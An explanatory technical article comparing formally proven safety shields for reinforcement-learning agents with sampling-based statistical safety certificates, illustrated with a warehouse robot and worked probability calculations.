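# Statistical safety certificates and proof-based shields: what each guarantees and assumes

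## Two kinds of safety guarantee

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, to make a sequence of decisions. The agent picks an action, and its environment changes in response and returns a reward. Over many rounds, the agent settles on a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high reward. This procedure does not guarantee safety. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the main reason, which is that an agent has to try actions to learn their consequences, and some of those trials may do harm. Penalties for harmful actions make them rarer, but the agent may still choose one even after training.

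Two families of methods provide safety guarantees. In the first, engineers write a model of the environment, formally prove which actions are safe enough in that model, and place a component called a shield between the agent and the environment to block all other actions. In the second, engineers run the agent many times, or collect other data about it, and compute a bound on how often it will fail, called a statistical certificate. Both can lead to nearly the same claim, such as "the risk of a collision is at most one per cent", but the claim rests on different evidence in each case and can be false for different reasons.

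### The robot in the aisle

Consider a warehouse robot that has to cross an aisle where people walk. Each trip takes 20 decisions, and at each one the robot can wait, creep forward or drive at normal speed. The operator accepts a collision in at most 1 trip in 100. (A real warehouse would want a much lower figure; the round number keeps the arithmetic short.)

The standard mathematical model for such a situation is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state. For the robot, a state might record its position, its speed and the position of the nearest person. If the robot creeps forward with a person two metres away, the model might assign probability 0.70 to the person standing still, 0.29 to a step back and 0.01 to a step into the robot's path. These probabilities depend only on the current state and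 action, not on how the robot and the person got there.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) defines a policy as a function from the whole path so far to a probability distribution over the actions now available. A policy may therefore have memory and choose at random. Fixing a policy leaves no choices open in the model, and the probability of a collision becomes a definite number.

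A safety requirement marks some states as bad and sets a threshold, and a policy is safe if its probability of reaching a bad state is at or below that threshold. Some requirements have a time limit and some do not. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of each: the agent must never collide, and it must not reach an unsafe position within 30 steps. For the robot, the probability of reaching a collision state within the 20 decisions of a trip must be at most 0.01. This requirement does not cover delivery times, so a robot that never leaves its dock meets it, because it never enters the aisle.

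### The two statements side by side

| | Shield with a proof | Statistical certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Every policy that the shield permits has a collision probability of at most 0.01 per trip in model M. | With confidence at least 1 − β over the data, the probability that a fresh trip ends in a collision is at most ε. |
| What it covers | All permitted policies, in the model | The policy that made the test trips, under the conditions of the test |
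| Evidence | The states and probabilities written into M | A finite number of recorded trips |
| Main assumption | M describes the warehouse correctly | Future trips come from the same distribution as the recorded ones |

Heck and colleagues call the property in the left-hand column strong safety, meaning that the shield's corrections make any policy safe within the assumed model. The guarantee is about M, and it carries over to the real aisle only if M describes the aisle correctly. Covering all policies is still an advantage. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), an early paper on the technique, points out that a shield depends on the abstraction of the environment and on the specification, but not on the details of the learning algorithm. The robot can therefore keep learning behind its shield and the proof still applies. A certificate from test trips covers only the tested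 policy, so it no longer applies if the operator retrains the robot.

The right-hand column contains two probabilities. The violation probability, ε, bounds the chance that a fresh trial, from the same source as the recorded ones, breaks the requirement. No finite test reveals that chance exactly. Suppose the robot's true collision rate is 2 per cent, twice what the operator allows. It will still complete 100 independent test trips without a collision about 13 per cent of the time (0.98 to the power 100), and an operator who trusted the clean record would then approve a robot that breaks the rule. The confidence, 1 − β, limits this risk, because β bounds the probability that an unrepresentative sample invalidates the bound on violations (*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, 2026).

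Statements of this form are called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, a term from the learning theory that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. "Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to 1 − β. *SMC-ES* (2026), which presents a method for designing control policies, applies the form to reward as well as safety. With the stated confidence, the probability of a scenario in which the policy breaks a safety constraint or earns less than a declared minimum reward is at most ε. In *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) write the guarantee as a probability over new cases nested inside a probability over draws of the data. Many such bounds are also distribution-free, meaning they hold for any distribution of cases, provided that the data and the deployment cases come from the same one.

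Samari and colleagues also warn against confusing two sources of chance. The 0.01 in the proof concerns randomness in the system, such as a person stepping forward, while β concerns randomness in which trips the engineers recorded. A proof about a model that someone wrote down has no β because it uses no sample.

In the robot's case, both the proof and the certificate allow failures, at the same rate. A proof can guarantee zero risk, but only if the model contains a way to avoid every collision.

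### Failure rate, confidence and trust in the assumptions

A safety claim involves three things that people often confuse. The failure rate is the fraction of trips that end in a collision. The confidence is the probability, over random draws of the data, that the bound on this rate is true. Trust in the assumptions is the degree of belief that the model or the sampling matches the warehouse, and neither ε nor β measures it.

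The confusion matters most when β is very small. For one important family of certificates, the scenario approach, Samari and colleagues note that engineers can set β as low as 10⁻¹⁰ without needing many more samples, whereas the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/ε. But a confidence of 99.99999999 per cent only protects against an unlucky draw of samples. If every test trip took place on a weekday morning and the robot then works the night shift, when staff run with hand trucks, the collision rate at night can be many times ε even though β has not changed. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) makes the same point about simulation-based testing in general, whose conclusions depend strongly on how representative the sampled operating conditions are.

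A proof-based guarantee has no β, which is easy to misread as certainty. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep a system out of every state that the model labels "collision", but cannot ensure that a camera system classifies an object correctly. They add that if the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield will not protect against reaching it. For example, if the robot's model assumes that a person moves at most one grid cell per decision, and someone runs and covers two, the robot can hit them even though the proof is still mathematically correct.

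*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives templates for safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It separates the doubt that comes from a statistical technique from other doubts, such as whether an assumption is wrong, and requires an explicit justification for any rule that combines them. It also says that such rules are still very much a research topic and that in many situations the treatment will be qualitative. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) likewise makes confidence in a claim depend on the doubts and assumptions surrounding it. An operator who is only 90 per cent sure that nights resemble mornings has little reason to be more than about 90 per cent confident in the certificate at night, however small β is. Collecting more morning trips will not improve that 90 per cent, because it is a judgement about whether nights resemble mornings.

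A proof-based guarantee can also come with a confidence level if the model's probabilities are learned from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) learns sets of transition probabilities that contain the true ones with a chosen confidence, and the shield's guarantee then holds for the real system with the same confidence.

### Independent and exchangeable data

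A certificate has to assume some link between recorded trips and future ones. The strongest assumption in common use is that all trips, past and future, are independent and identically distributed, like repeated throws of the same die. Independent means that the outcome of one trip carries no information about the outcome of another, and identically distributed means that every trip has the same probability of each outcome.

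Independent samples are hard to obtain. The 20 positions that the robot passes through on one trip are not independent, because each depends on the one before. Samari and colleagues observe that methods requiring independent samples typically need a separate run for each sample, which is slow, costly and disruptive in practice, so these methods mainly suit simulators.

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than being independent and identically distributed. Data are exchangeable if shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* that independent and identically distributed data are always exchangeable, but the reverse is not true.

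For example, suppose the cleaning crew tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to mop the aisle wet or dry, and the floor stays that way all day. The robot collides in 0.2 per cent of trips on a dry floor and 1.8 per cent on a wet one, which averages to the permitted 1 per cent. The order of trips within a day does not matter, so they are exchangeable. But they are not independent, because a collision on the first trip raises the probability of a wet floor from 0.5 to 0.9, and with it the risk on the next trip from 1 per cent to 1.64 per cent.

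Even exchangeability can easily fail. If the engineers test the robot all Monday, then toss the coin again before deploying it on Tuesday, the Tuesday trips are not interchangeable with the Monday ones. Gradual brake wear also breaks exchangeability, because later trips are riskier than earlier ones and so their order matters. Conformal prediction, which uses past prediction errors to bound the error on the next case, needs only exchangeable data, while bounds computed from failure counts in repeated trials usually need independence.

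### Per decision, per trip, without end

Any probability of failure refers to some unit of activity, and claims about safety often leave the unit out.

Suppose the engineers guarantee that each of the robot's decisions carries a collision risk of at most 1 per cent, and a trip has 20 decisions. If every decision carries the full 1 per cent risk, the robot finishes without a collision with probability 0.99 to the power 20, or about 0.82, so roughly 18 trips in 100 end in a collision. To keep the risk for a whole trip within 1 per cent this way, the engineers have to hold each decision to 0.05 per cent. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) makes this conversion formally. It starts with a bound on the risk of one step that holds from every state in the safe region, then chains that bound over k steps, with a confidence level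 for the data behind it.

A risk limit on each plan has the same weakness as a risk limit on each decision. *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty* (Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2017) describes a robot that always follows a path with a collision probability below 0.3. Most of the danger on its first path comes from the first obstacle. After passing it, the robot replans and picks a riskier route, again with a collision probability below 0.3. The robot never breaks its limit, but its overall collision probability is 0.51. The paper's remedy is to apply a single limit to the risk already taken and the risk still ahead combined.

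The operator's requirement of 1 collision in 100 trips is a per-trip guarantee, so the proof or test must cover the whole trip. Könighofer and colleagues use this type of limit in a demonstration with a delivery drone that wind may blow off course. Their shield looks 20 time steps ahead and allows a risk of 0, 3 or 5 per cent, depending on the setting. They suggest basing this horizon on the mission time, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure requires.

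A per-trip guarantee limits the risk of a single trip, but the chance of at least one collision grows with the number of trips. A robot that makes 200 independent trips a day, each with a collision probability of exactly 1 per cent, has at least one collision on about 87 per cent of days. Könighofer and colleagues point out that over an unlimited horizon, even an event with a very low probability at any one time will eventually happen with probability one.

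*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a paper on software agents in long dialogues, shows that failure becomes almost certain if the risk stays above some fixed positive level at every safety-critical opportunity and the opportunities never stop. The number of opportunities matters, not the length of the operation, so for the robot only crossings with somebody in the aisle would count. If the risk shrinks fast enough, failure need not become almost certain. For example, if the risk is 1 per cent on the first such crossing and halves on each one after that, the total risk over all crossings is at most 2 per cent.

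Few warehouses get safer at that pace. A more direct way to guarantee safety with no time limit is to have no risk at any step. Sampling alone cannot establish this, since Samari and colleagues note that, within the scenario approach, pushing ε to zero takes an unlimited number of samples. A proof can establish it in a model that leaves out probabilities and treats the environment as an opponent free to make any move the model contains. The robot must then treat every person in the aisle as someone who may try to get hit at any moment, so on a busy day it might never be allowed to cross.

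## What a shield's proof establishes

A shield that tolerates a small risk can let the robot cross a busy aisle. Its designers must then decide how much risk to allow for each action and prove what those risks add up to over a trip.

### Computing a shield

The program works backwards from the collision states to find, for every state in the model, the lowest probability of a collision within the next n decisions that any policy could achieve. With no decisions left, that probability is 1 in a collision state and 0 in every other state. With one decision left, the program takes each available action, averages the collision probabilities of the states it may lead to, weighted by how likely each state is, and keeps the smallest average. It repeats this step until it has looked n decisions ahead. Collision states keep the probability 1 throughout.

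The value of an action a in state s is then

value(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · v(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving to s′, and v(s′) is the lowest achievable collision probability from there. The shield blocks the action if its value exceeds a threshold, λ.

In one example, the robot is two metres from a person who steps into its path with probability 0.01. In the model, a stationary robot never collides, braking from a creep fails 5 per cent of the time, and braking from normal speed fails half the time.

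| Action | Value | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | Permitted | Permitted |
| Creep forward | 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 | Permitted | Permitted |
| Drive at normal speed | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 | Permitted | Blocked |

These values, including the 0.0005 for creeping, are correct only if the robot behaves as safely as possible after the current decision, and nothing forces it to. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, consider the opposite assumption, that the agent makes the worst possible choices afterwards. A threshold on values calculated this way would limit the risk whatever the agent did later, but they warn that it may be too restrictive and may leave some states with no permitted action. For the robot, even waiting would fail the test at λ = 0.01, because it could still drive at the next 19 decisions, with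 a collision risk of at least 9 per cent.

Model checking, the formal technique behind these calculations, can take too much computation as models grow. Jansen and colleagues keep it feasible by modelling only what matters for safety. In the game Pac-Man, for example, the shield needs the positions of the player and the ghosts but not which dots the player has eaten. For one maze, this cuts the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². They also look only ten steps ahead and compute the shield piece by piece, and computing it for their largest maze took about six hours.

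Their other test was a simulated warehouse, where a fork-lift learned to collect packages among other fork-lifts. Without a shield, 16 per cent of training episodes succeeded. With a shield at the eight crossings nearest the exit, 71 per cent did. The other 29 per cent still failed, and the shield's type of threshold does not limit the total risk.

### Relative and absolute thresholds

Jansen and colleagues compare each action with the safest one available in the same state. Their shield permits an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action, where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and with δ = 0.5 an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that a relative threshold is useful because it never blocks the safest action, so the agent always has a move.

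The ratio works poorly when the safest action carries either no risk or a high risk. If it carries no risk, as waiting does for the robot, any δ above zero blocks every action with any risk, so the robot never creeps past anyone. Heck and colleagues saw this in their benchmarks, all of which contained a risk-free policy. If the safest action leads to a collision 30 per cent of the time, a shield with δ = 0.5 also permits an action that does so 60 per cent of the time.

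Moderate risks can also accumulate. Heck and colleagues describe a small model in which every route ends with an unavoidable 10 per cent risk of failure. Two optional actions along the way each add another 10 per cent risk. Either action raises the remaining risk from 10 to 19 per cent, which a shield with δ = 0.5 permits. A policy that takes both fails 27.1 per cent of the time.

Comparing differences instead of ratios does not solve the problem. In a power-management benchmark with a risk limit of 1 per cent, a shield that compared differences blocked nothing, and an agent that optimised only for reward failed with probability 0.479. Shields that Heck and colleagues prove safe kept the same agent's failure probability to 1 per cent and still permitted about 79 per cent of its choices.

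An absolute threshold applies the same λ in every state, however good or bad the alternatives are. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove what this achieves for an agent that always knows its true state. Their theorem has two conditions: the shield permits at least one action in the starting state, and the agent never reaches a state, short of an unsafe one, in which the shield permits none. Then, whichever permitted actions the agent picks, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n′ steps is at most

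1 − (1 − λ)^n′.

An unsafe state has value 1, so an action with a value of at most λ leads directly to one with probability at most λ. If the agent reaches any other state, the second condition ensures that it again has a permitted action, so the same limit applies to the next step. The agent therefore avoids unsafe states at each step with probability at least 1 − λ, and over all n′ steps with probability at least (1 − λ)^n′.

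With λ = 0.01, the bound over the robot's 20 decisions is 18.2 per cent. Limiting it to 1 per cent for the whole trip again requires a λ of about 0.0005 per decision.

The bound does not depend on the lookahead n. Scarbro and colleagues show with a simple example that looking further ahead need not make a shield safer. Suppose an agent can always choose between a risk-free action and one that fails with probability λ. However far the shield looks ahead, the risky action has the value λ, because the agent could take the risk-free action from then on. An agent that takes the risky action every time reaches the bound exactly. A longer lookahead may still help in a particular system, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

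### States with no permitted action

The second condition of the theorem is hard to meet, and the robot's small model fails it. One creep in every 100 leads to a state where the person has stepped into the robot's path. The best response there is to brake, which fails 5 per cent of the time. This failure rate is 100 times λ = 0.0005, so the shield permits no action. Scarbro and colleagues call such states stuck. They construct a model in which a permitted action leads to a stuck state with a probability as close to one as desired, so there is no general bound on the probability of getting stuck.

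Most shields therefore have a fallback for when no action is safe enough. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* allows the safest action. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) permits every action whose safety probability is within a margin κ of the best. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes in its definitions that a safe enough action always exists, but in practice uses a similar margin when none does.

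The risk of the trip depends on which fallback the robot uses. If it always brakes, the total risk is 0.0005 for each creep and about 1 per cent for creeping through the whole trip, as intended. If it could also swerve, which fails 9 per cent of the time, the shield with κ = 0.05 would permit that too. Swerving every time instead of braking would raise the risk to 0.0009 for each creep and about 1.8 per cent for the trip, although the threshold would still be 0.0005.

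Scarbro and colleagues suggest other responses to a stuck state, such as handing control to a person or treating it as a warning. They also propose measuring before deployment how often the system gets stuck. Raising λ or changing the lookahead can remove stuck states in a particular model, though a higher λ also loosens the bound.

### Budgets for a whole trip

Brorholt and colleagues note that shields of this kind have no memory, which keeps the computation manageable but means they do not account for the risk the agent has already taken. A robot that has waited 19 times gets the same λ for its twentieth decision as one that has crept 19 times. A shield that tracks the path can allocate the permitted risk more sensibly.

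Even then, no shield can be perfect in every respect. Heck and colleagues prove that for some models no shield both keeps every policy within a risk limit and leaves every safe policy alone. Their example works like a coin toss that sends the agent left or right. On each side one action leads to certain failure, and the limit is 50 per cent. A policy that takes the fatal action only on the left is within the limit, as is one that takes it only on the right, but a policy that takes it on both sides always fails. A shield that sees the agent on the left cannot know what it would have done on the right. It has to give up some safe policies or admit an unsafe one. (If the limit is zero, the conflict disappears, and the classical shield is both safe and as permissive as possible.)

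Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this conflict by giving each state a violation budget, the probability of failure still allowed, and requiring the agent to declare with every action how it divides that budget among the possible next states. In the coin-toss example, the agent must assign the whole budget to one side before the toss. With this information, the shield can admit every safe policy and no unsafe one. The earlier *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise starts from an upper bound on the failure probability, which must be within the limit at the initial state, and proves that every memoryless policy inside its shield is safe.

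### A valid proof about the wrong warehouse

Suppose the engineers choose λ = 0.0005 with braking as the only fallback, and prove that no permitted policy has a trip risk above about 1 per cent. They measured the brakes on a clean floor, where 5 per cent of emergency stops failed, but the real aisle is dusty and 20 per cent fail. The true risk of a creep is then 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002 per decision, and a robot that creeps at all 20 decisions collides on about 3.9 per cent of its trips.

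The proof is still valid for its model. With the correct figure, creeping would have had a value of 0.002 and the shield would have blocked it.

Model errors also compound over a trip. If the brakes fail 20 per cent of the time and people step forward in 4 per cent of cases, not 1 per cent, the risk is 0.008 per decision and about 15 per cent per trip. Jansen and colleagues give this accumulation as one reason for limiting their guarantees to a fixed number of steps. An error in the other direction leaves the robot safe but makes it wait more often than it needs to.

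The transition probabilities are only one of the premises that carry a proof from the model to the building:

- The transition probabilities are right. Scarbro and colleagues model an aircraft that steers along a taxiway, and assume that a steering command takes effect 90 per cent of the time, with the rest split between the other two commands to allow for wind and actuator errors. Every result about the aircraft depends on that figure.
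- The abstraction keeps what matters. The same model sorts the aircraft's distance from the centreline into five ranges and its heading into three, giving 15 states, and treats all positions within a state alike. Jansen and colleagues group positions into zones, such as near and far, and assume that other agents behave the same way throughout a zone. If people react differently to a robot at two metres and at three, a single "near" zone hides the difference.
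- The system reads its state correctly. The Scarbro theorem requires this outright. The paper also builds a shield for cameras that make mistakes, but leaves a proof of its overall safety to future work.
- The written requirement captures the harm. A proof that the robot never touches a person does not cover a box that falls off it.
- The running software matches the verified design. Small departures can matter. Heck and colleagues describe a shield that grows more permissive as it observes the agent. Updating it between episodes preserves the guarantee, but updating it after every step can admit unsafe policies, even though each version along the way is safe.

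The requirement and the abstraction deserve particular suspicion, because checking the mathematics again will not expose a mistake in either of them.

### What sampling cannot supply

If the premises hold, a proof covers every policy the shield permits, including those the robot has yet to learn. No practical number of test trips can do this, because trips under one policy don't show how safe another is. Heck and colleagues tested an agent that chose its actions at random in a simulated drone delivery task. Without a shield, the agent was practically certain to reach a bad state. With one of their provably safe shields and the limit set to 1 per cent, its risk was 1 per cent, and the shield still permitted about 76 per cent of its choices.

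The other is coverage of rare events. Suppose a chain of events in the model, such as a brake fault while two people cross from opposite sides, has a probability of one in a million per trip. The calculation gives it exactly that weight, whereas a test of 10,000 trips would miss it 99 per cent of the time. However, sampling real trips can reveal hazards that nobody thought to put in the model. If pallets sometimes slide off a shelf, the robot may encounter one during testing, but a calculation on a model without falling pallets cannot account for them.

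### Whether the world can be modelled

A broader objection is that the physical world cannot be modelled this way, because proofs apply to symbols, not to floors, brakes or people. Formal checks of a spacecraft's landing software can exclude certain bugs, but the landing can still fail because of a faulty transistor or a gust of wind. Developers of self-driving cars verify parts of their software, yet no car comes with a proof that it will not crash. Even an accurate model of people would need accurate data about their current state, and someone would still have to confirm that the physical machine matches the one in the proof. Researchers who build shields accept part of this objection. Brorholt and colleagues call the need for a fully specified model the key limitation of probabilistic model checking, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write that the required knowledge is seldom available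 in practice.

Defenders of proofs reply that a useful claim can be much narrower than the critics suppose. Proving that a synthesis machine cannot produce the sequences on a given list is a far smaller task than proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, which would require simulating its effects on the human body. Likewise, the robot's model needs to cover where people may step in the next second, not why they are in the warehouse. This reply works well for collisions, which are easy to define, but is much weaker for harms that are hard to define, such as whether a chatbot's answer will mislead someone who reads it out of context.

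Another approach is to replace exact probabilities with ranges and prove safety for the worst case, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do with ranges learned from data. If braking fails somewhere between 5 and 20 per cent of the time, the shield uses 20 per cent. It then blocks creeping at λ = 0.0005, so the robot has to wait whenever someone stands two metres away. Ranges do not help with events that the model excludes, however. Brorholt and colleagues estimate the probabilities while the agent learns, but still assume that the list of possible next states is known. If that list omits a person running across two cells at once, widening the ranges for the other entries will not add that possibility.

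The strongest practical reply is that, although the guarantee is conditional, its conditions are easier to test than the robot's safety as a whole. Safety is hard to test directly when the target is a collision risk of 0.0005 per decision. The proof reduces much of that question to how often people step forward and how often the brakes fail, at rates of around 1 and 5 per cent respectively. Engineers can measure both with far fewer trials than they would need to count collisions.

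## Bounding a failure rate by repeated trials

Engineers estimate how often people step forward or brakes fail by counting events in repeated trials. They can also measure collisions directly by freezing the robot's policy, sending it on N trips and recording how many end in a collision. This test requires no model of people or brakes, but the trips must be independent and have the same probability of collision.

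### Counting collisions

If the true collision rate is p, one trip ends safely with probability 1 − p, and N independent trips all end safely with probability (1 − p)^N. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The engineers choose β, the risk of a wrong certificate that they will accept, and find the rate ε at which a clean record would have exactly that probability:

(1 − ε)^N = β, so ε = 1 − β^(1/N).

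A robot with a failure rate above ε would produce a clean record with probability less than β. Engineers who claim a rate of at most ε after a clean record therefore have at most a β chance of certifying a robot that exceeds it. For the operator's limit of 1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives 299 trips. At this confidence, the upper bound on the rate after N clean trips is about 3/N, so certifying a rate of one in a million takes about three million clean trips, or 41 years at 200 trips a day.

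If one collision occurs, the engineers can still bound the failure rate, but they need more trips. The bound is now the rate at which N trips would produce at most one collision with probability β. Bringing it down to 1 per cent takes 473 trips with one collision and 628 with two.

Clopper and Pearson turned this reasoning into a general interval in 1934. The upper end is the failure rate at which the observed count or a lower one has probability β/2, and the lower end is the rate at which the observed count or a higher one has probability β/2. Three collisions in 1,000 trips give a 95 per cent interval from about 0.06 to 0.87 per cent. Because the interval assigns half of β to each end, 299 trips without a collision give an upper end of 1.23 per cent rather than 1 per cent. An operator who cares only about the upper end can assign all of β to it and get the 1 per cent bound. Statisticians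 often call the interval "exact", which Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, consider slightly misleading, since for many true rates it contains the true rate more often than its stated confidence level.

All of these numbers depend on the trips being independent. Suppose the engineers make all 299 trips on one day, and the cleaning crew's coin flip determines whether the floor is wet or dry that day. A robot with an average failure rate of 1 per cent then passes about 28 per cent of the time instead of 5, because on a dry day it has a better than even chance of making every trip without a failure. Spreading the trips over 299 different days would bring the figure back to 5 per cent.

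### The price of a simpler formula

Many programs use a formula that goes back to Okamoto (1959) and that Hoeffding generalised in 1963. It gives the number of trials after which the observed rate lies within a margin h of the true rate, with confidence 1 − β:

N ≥ ln(2/β) / (2h²).

With h = 0.01 and β = 0.05, this comes to 18,445 trials. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) report that the Clopper-Pearson method needs 9,701 trials in the worst case for the same margin.

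The two figures differ because Clopper and Pearson use exact binomial probabilities, while Hoeffding's formula uses a simpler upper bound on them. Both figures allow for an observed rate of one half, where rates fluctuate most from sample to sample. Safety engineers deal with rates near zero, which fluctuate much less. Clopper-Pearson intervals are narrower there but Hoeffding's are not, so Hoeffding's formula wastes far more trials. After 299 clean trips, the one-sided version of Hoeffding's bound only shows that the collision rate is below 7.1 per cent. It would take 14,979 clean trips to bring that bound down to 1 per cent.

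### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking applies the same counting to simulated runs of a model. Engineers write the requirement in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. In probabilistic computation tree logic, for example, they can state that the probability of reaching a collision state within 20 steps is at most 0.01. A simulator generates each run by drawing every next state with the probabilities in the model, and a program checks whether the run reaches a collision state within 20 steps. The number of runs that do can be treated statistically like the number of collisions on real trips.

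The backward calculation behind a shield, a form of exhaustive probabilistic model checking, has to cover every state that matters to the requirement, whereas a simulator only has to store the current state. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* that sampling easily handles models with billions of states. The number of runs depends on the margin and the confidence, not on the size of the model. Sampling also works for some types of model that have no effective exhaustive algorithm.

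In exchange, the engineers accept a risk β of a wrong answer, in addition to any error in the model. If the model uses the wrong figure for the brakes, running more simulated trips will not correct it. Real trips carry only the risk β, but they are slow and can hurt people.

Engineers who need to know only whether the rate is above or below a threshold can often stop early. Wald's sequential probability ratio test compares two rates, say 0.5 and 1 per cent, after every trip. Each trip without a collision is slightly more likely under the lower rate, by a factor of 0.995/0.99, and each collision is twice as likely under the higher one. The engineers multiply these factors together and stop when the record is 20 times as likely under one rate as under the other. A robot that never collides passes after 595 trips. Each collision offsets about 138 clean trips, and five collisions within the first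 98 trips end the test with a rejection. A robot with a true rate of 1 per cent or more passes at most 5 per cent of the time, and one with a rate of 0.5 per cent or less fails at most 5 per cent of the time. The test doesn't limit the probability of either result for rates between these two, so Budde and colleagues count this indifference region as part of its margin of error.

Wang, Roohi and colleagues (2020), in *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning*, do not use such a region. They assume instead that the true probability is not exactly equal to the threshold. Their algorithm then stops with probability one, but it may need a great many runs if the two are close.

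### Intervals that miss too often

A 95 per cent interval should contain the true rate at least 95 per cent of the time, whatever that rate is. In statistical model checking, a method with this property is called sound. Many textbook intervals reach 95 per cent only on average over all possible rates, and some are least reliable when failures are rare, the case that matters most for safety claims. The Wald interval's width, for instance, depends on the observed rate. If a robot completes 100 trips without a collision, the width is zero and the interval contains only the rate 0. A robot that collides on 2 per cent of its trips would get this result 13 per cent of the time.

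Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods in 11 statistical model checkers. Of the 8 tools that let the user fix the number of runs in advance, 5 use a sound method for probabilities, though 3 of those 5 use the wasteful Okamoto bound. Of the 10 tools that let the user fix the margin and then stop automatically, only 2 use a sound method, and both use the Okamoto bound.

The researchers then measured how much this matters on 44 benchmark problems that ask for an expected reward, an average quantity such as cost per run. They repeated each analysis 5,000 times at a nominal confidence level of 95 per cent. The normal interval fell short of that level by a statistically significant amount on 10 problems, and on the worst it was right 90.8 per cent of the time. The Chow-Robbins rule, which adds runs until the interval is narrow enough, fell short on 16 problems and was right only 72.3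 per cent of the time on the worst. Averaged over all the problems, the two methods were right 94.6 and 93.7 per cent of the time, which may explain why users had little reason to notice the shortfalls. The sound methods never fell short, but they were right nearly 100 per cent of the time, so they required more data than necessary.

Meggendorfer and two colleagues first classified the Wilson score interval, with a correction for small samples, as sound. Budde and colleagues, including the same three researchers, later classified it as unsound because, at high confidence levels, it misses the true rate too often when that rate is close to 0 or 1. They recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval and use it by default in their tool.

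Wasteful statistical methods also require many extra samples in programs that estimate every transition probability of an unknown model. On nine such problems, Meggendorfer and colleagues needed between 2 and 134 times fewer samples than the standard approach to reach the same precision. Better confidence intervals explain only part of the saving, since in a separate comparison they cut the samples by a factor of 1.2 to 1.44. Most of the rest comes from using the model's structure to identify the many transitions that don't affect the answer.

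### Looking at the data more than once

Extending a test after a collision breaks the guarantee. Engineers might plan 299 trips and, if exactly one ends in a collision, extend the test to 473, the number required when one collision is allowed. A robot with a collision rate of exactly 1 per cent would pass at 299 trips with probability 5.0 per cent and at 473 with a further 2.6 per cent, so the risk of a wrong certificate is 7.6 per cent. If the engineers also allow an extension to 628 trips after a second collision, the risk grows to about 9.3 per cent.

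The problem gets worse if the tester keeps checking indefinitely. The observed rate converges to the true one, but the interval also shrinks, and occasionally the observed rate strays far enough that the interval misses the true rate. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that for the common intervals, including Clopper-Pearson, there are true rates for which endless checking produces, with probability one, at least one interval that excludes the true rate, at any sufficiently small β. Each interval is still valid at a sample size fixed in advance, but the guarantee fails when the tester uses the results to decide when to stop.

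This mistake appears in published verification algorithms. They sample an unknown MDP, compute intervals, and repeat with more samples until the answer is precise enough, using the full β in every round. Kueffner and colleagues list six papers whose correctness proofs fail for this reason. They also found no case in which the implementations based on Hoeffding's bound fail reliably, because that bound is loose enough to leave room for the error. The practical damage so far may therefore be small, but it could grow if someone substitutes a tighter bound and keeps the loop.

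One remedy is to plan the looks and divide β among them. With two looks at 2.5 per cent each, the engineers need either 368 trips without a collision at the first look or 555 trips in total with at most one collision at the second. They must fix these numbers before the test starts.

A confidence sequence removes even this restriction. It consists of one interval for every sample size, and with probability at least 1 − β all the intervals contain the true rate at once. The engineers can therefore look after every trip and stop whenever they like. One way to construct such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets against a candidate rate q:

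1. The gambler starts with a stake of 1. Before each trip, the gambler names a predicted collision probability u, which may depend on all earlier trips.
2. A collision multiplies the stake by u/q, and a clean trip multiplies it by (1 − u)/(1 − q). If q is the true rate, the average multiplier is q · u/q + (1 − q) · (1 − u)/(1 − q) = 1, so the game is fair.
3. In a fair game that starts at 1, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/β is at most β, a result known as Ville's inequality. When the stake does reach 1/β, the engineers strike q off the list of possible rates.

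The rates still on the list form the interval. If the gambler starts by treating all rates as equally plausible, the engineers need 984 clean trips to strike off every rate of 1 per cent or more. They need 472 if the gambler first predicts a rate of about 1 per cent and then learns from the trips. They need only 299 if the gambler is sure that no collision will ever happen, but that gambler loses the entire stake at the first collision. The guarantee holds for all three gamblers, and a poor prediction only increases the number of trips needed.

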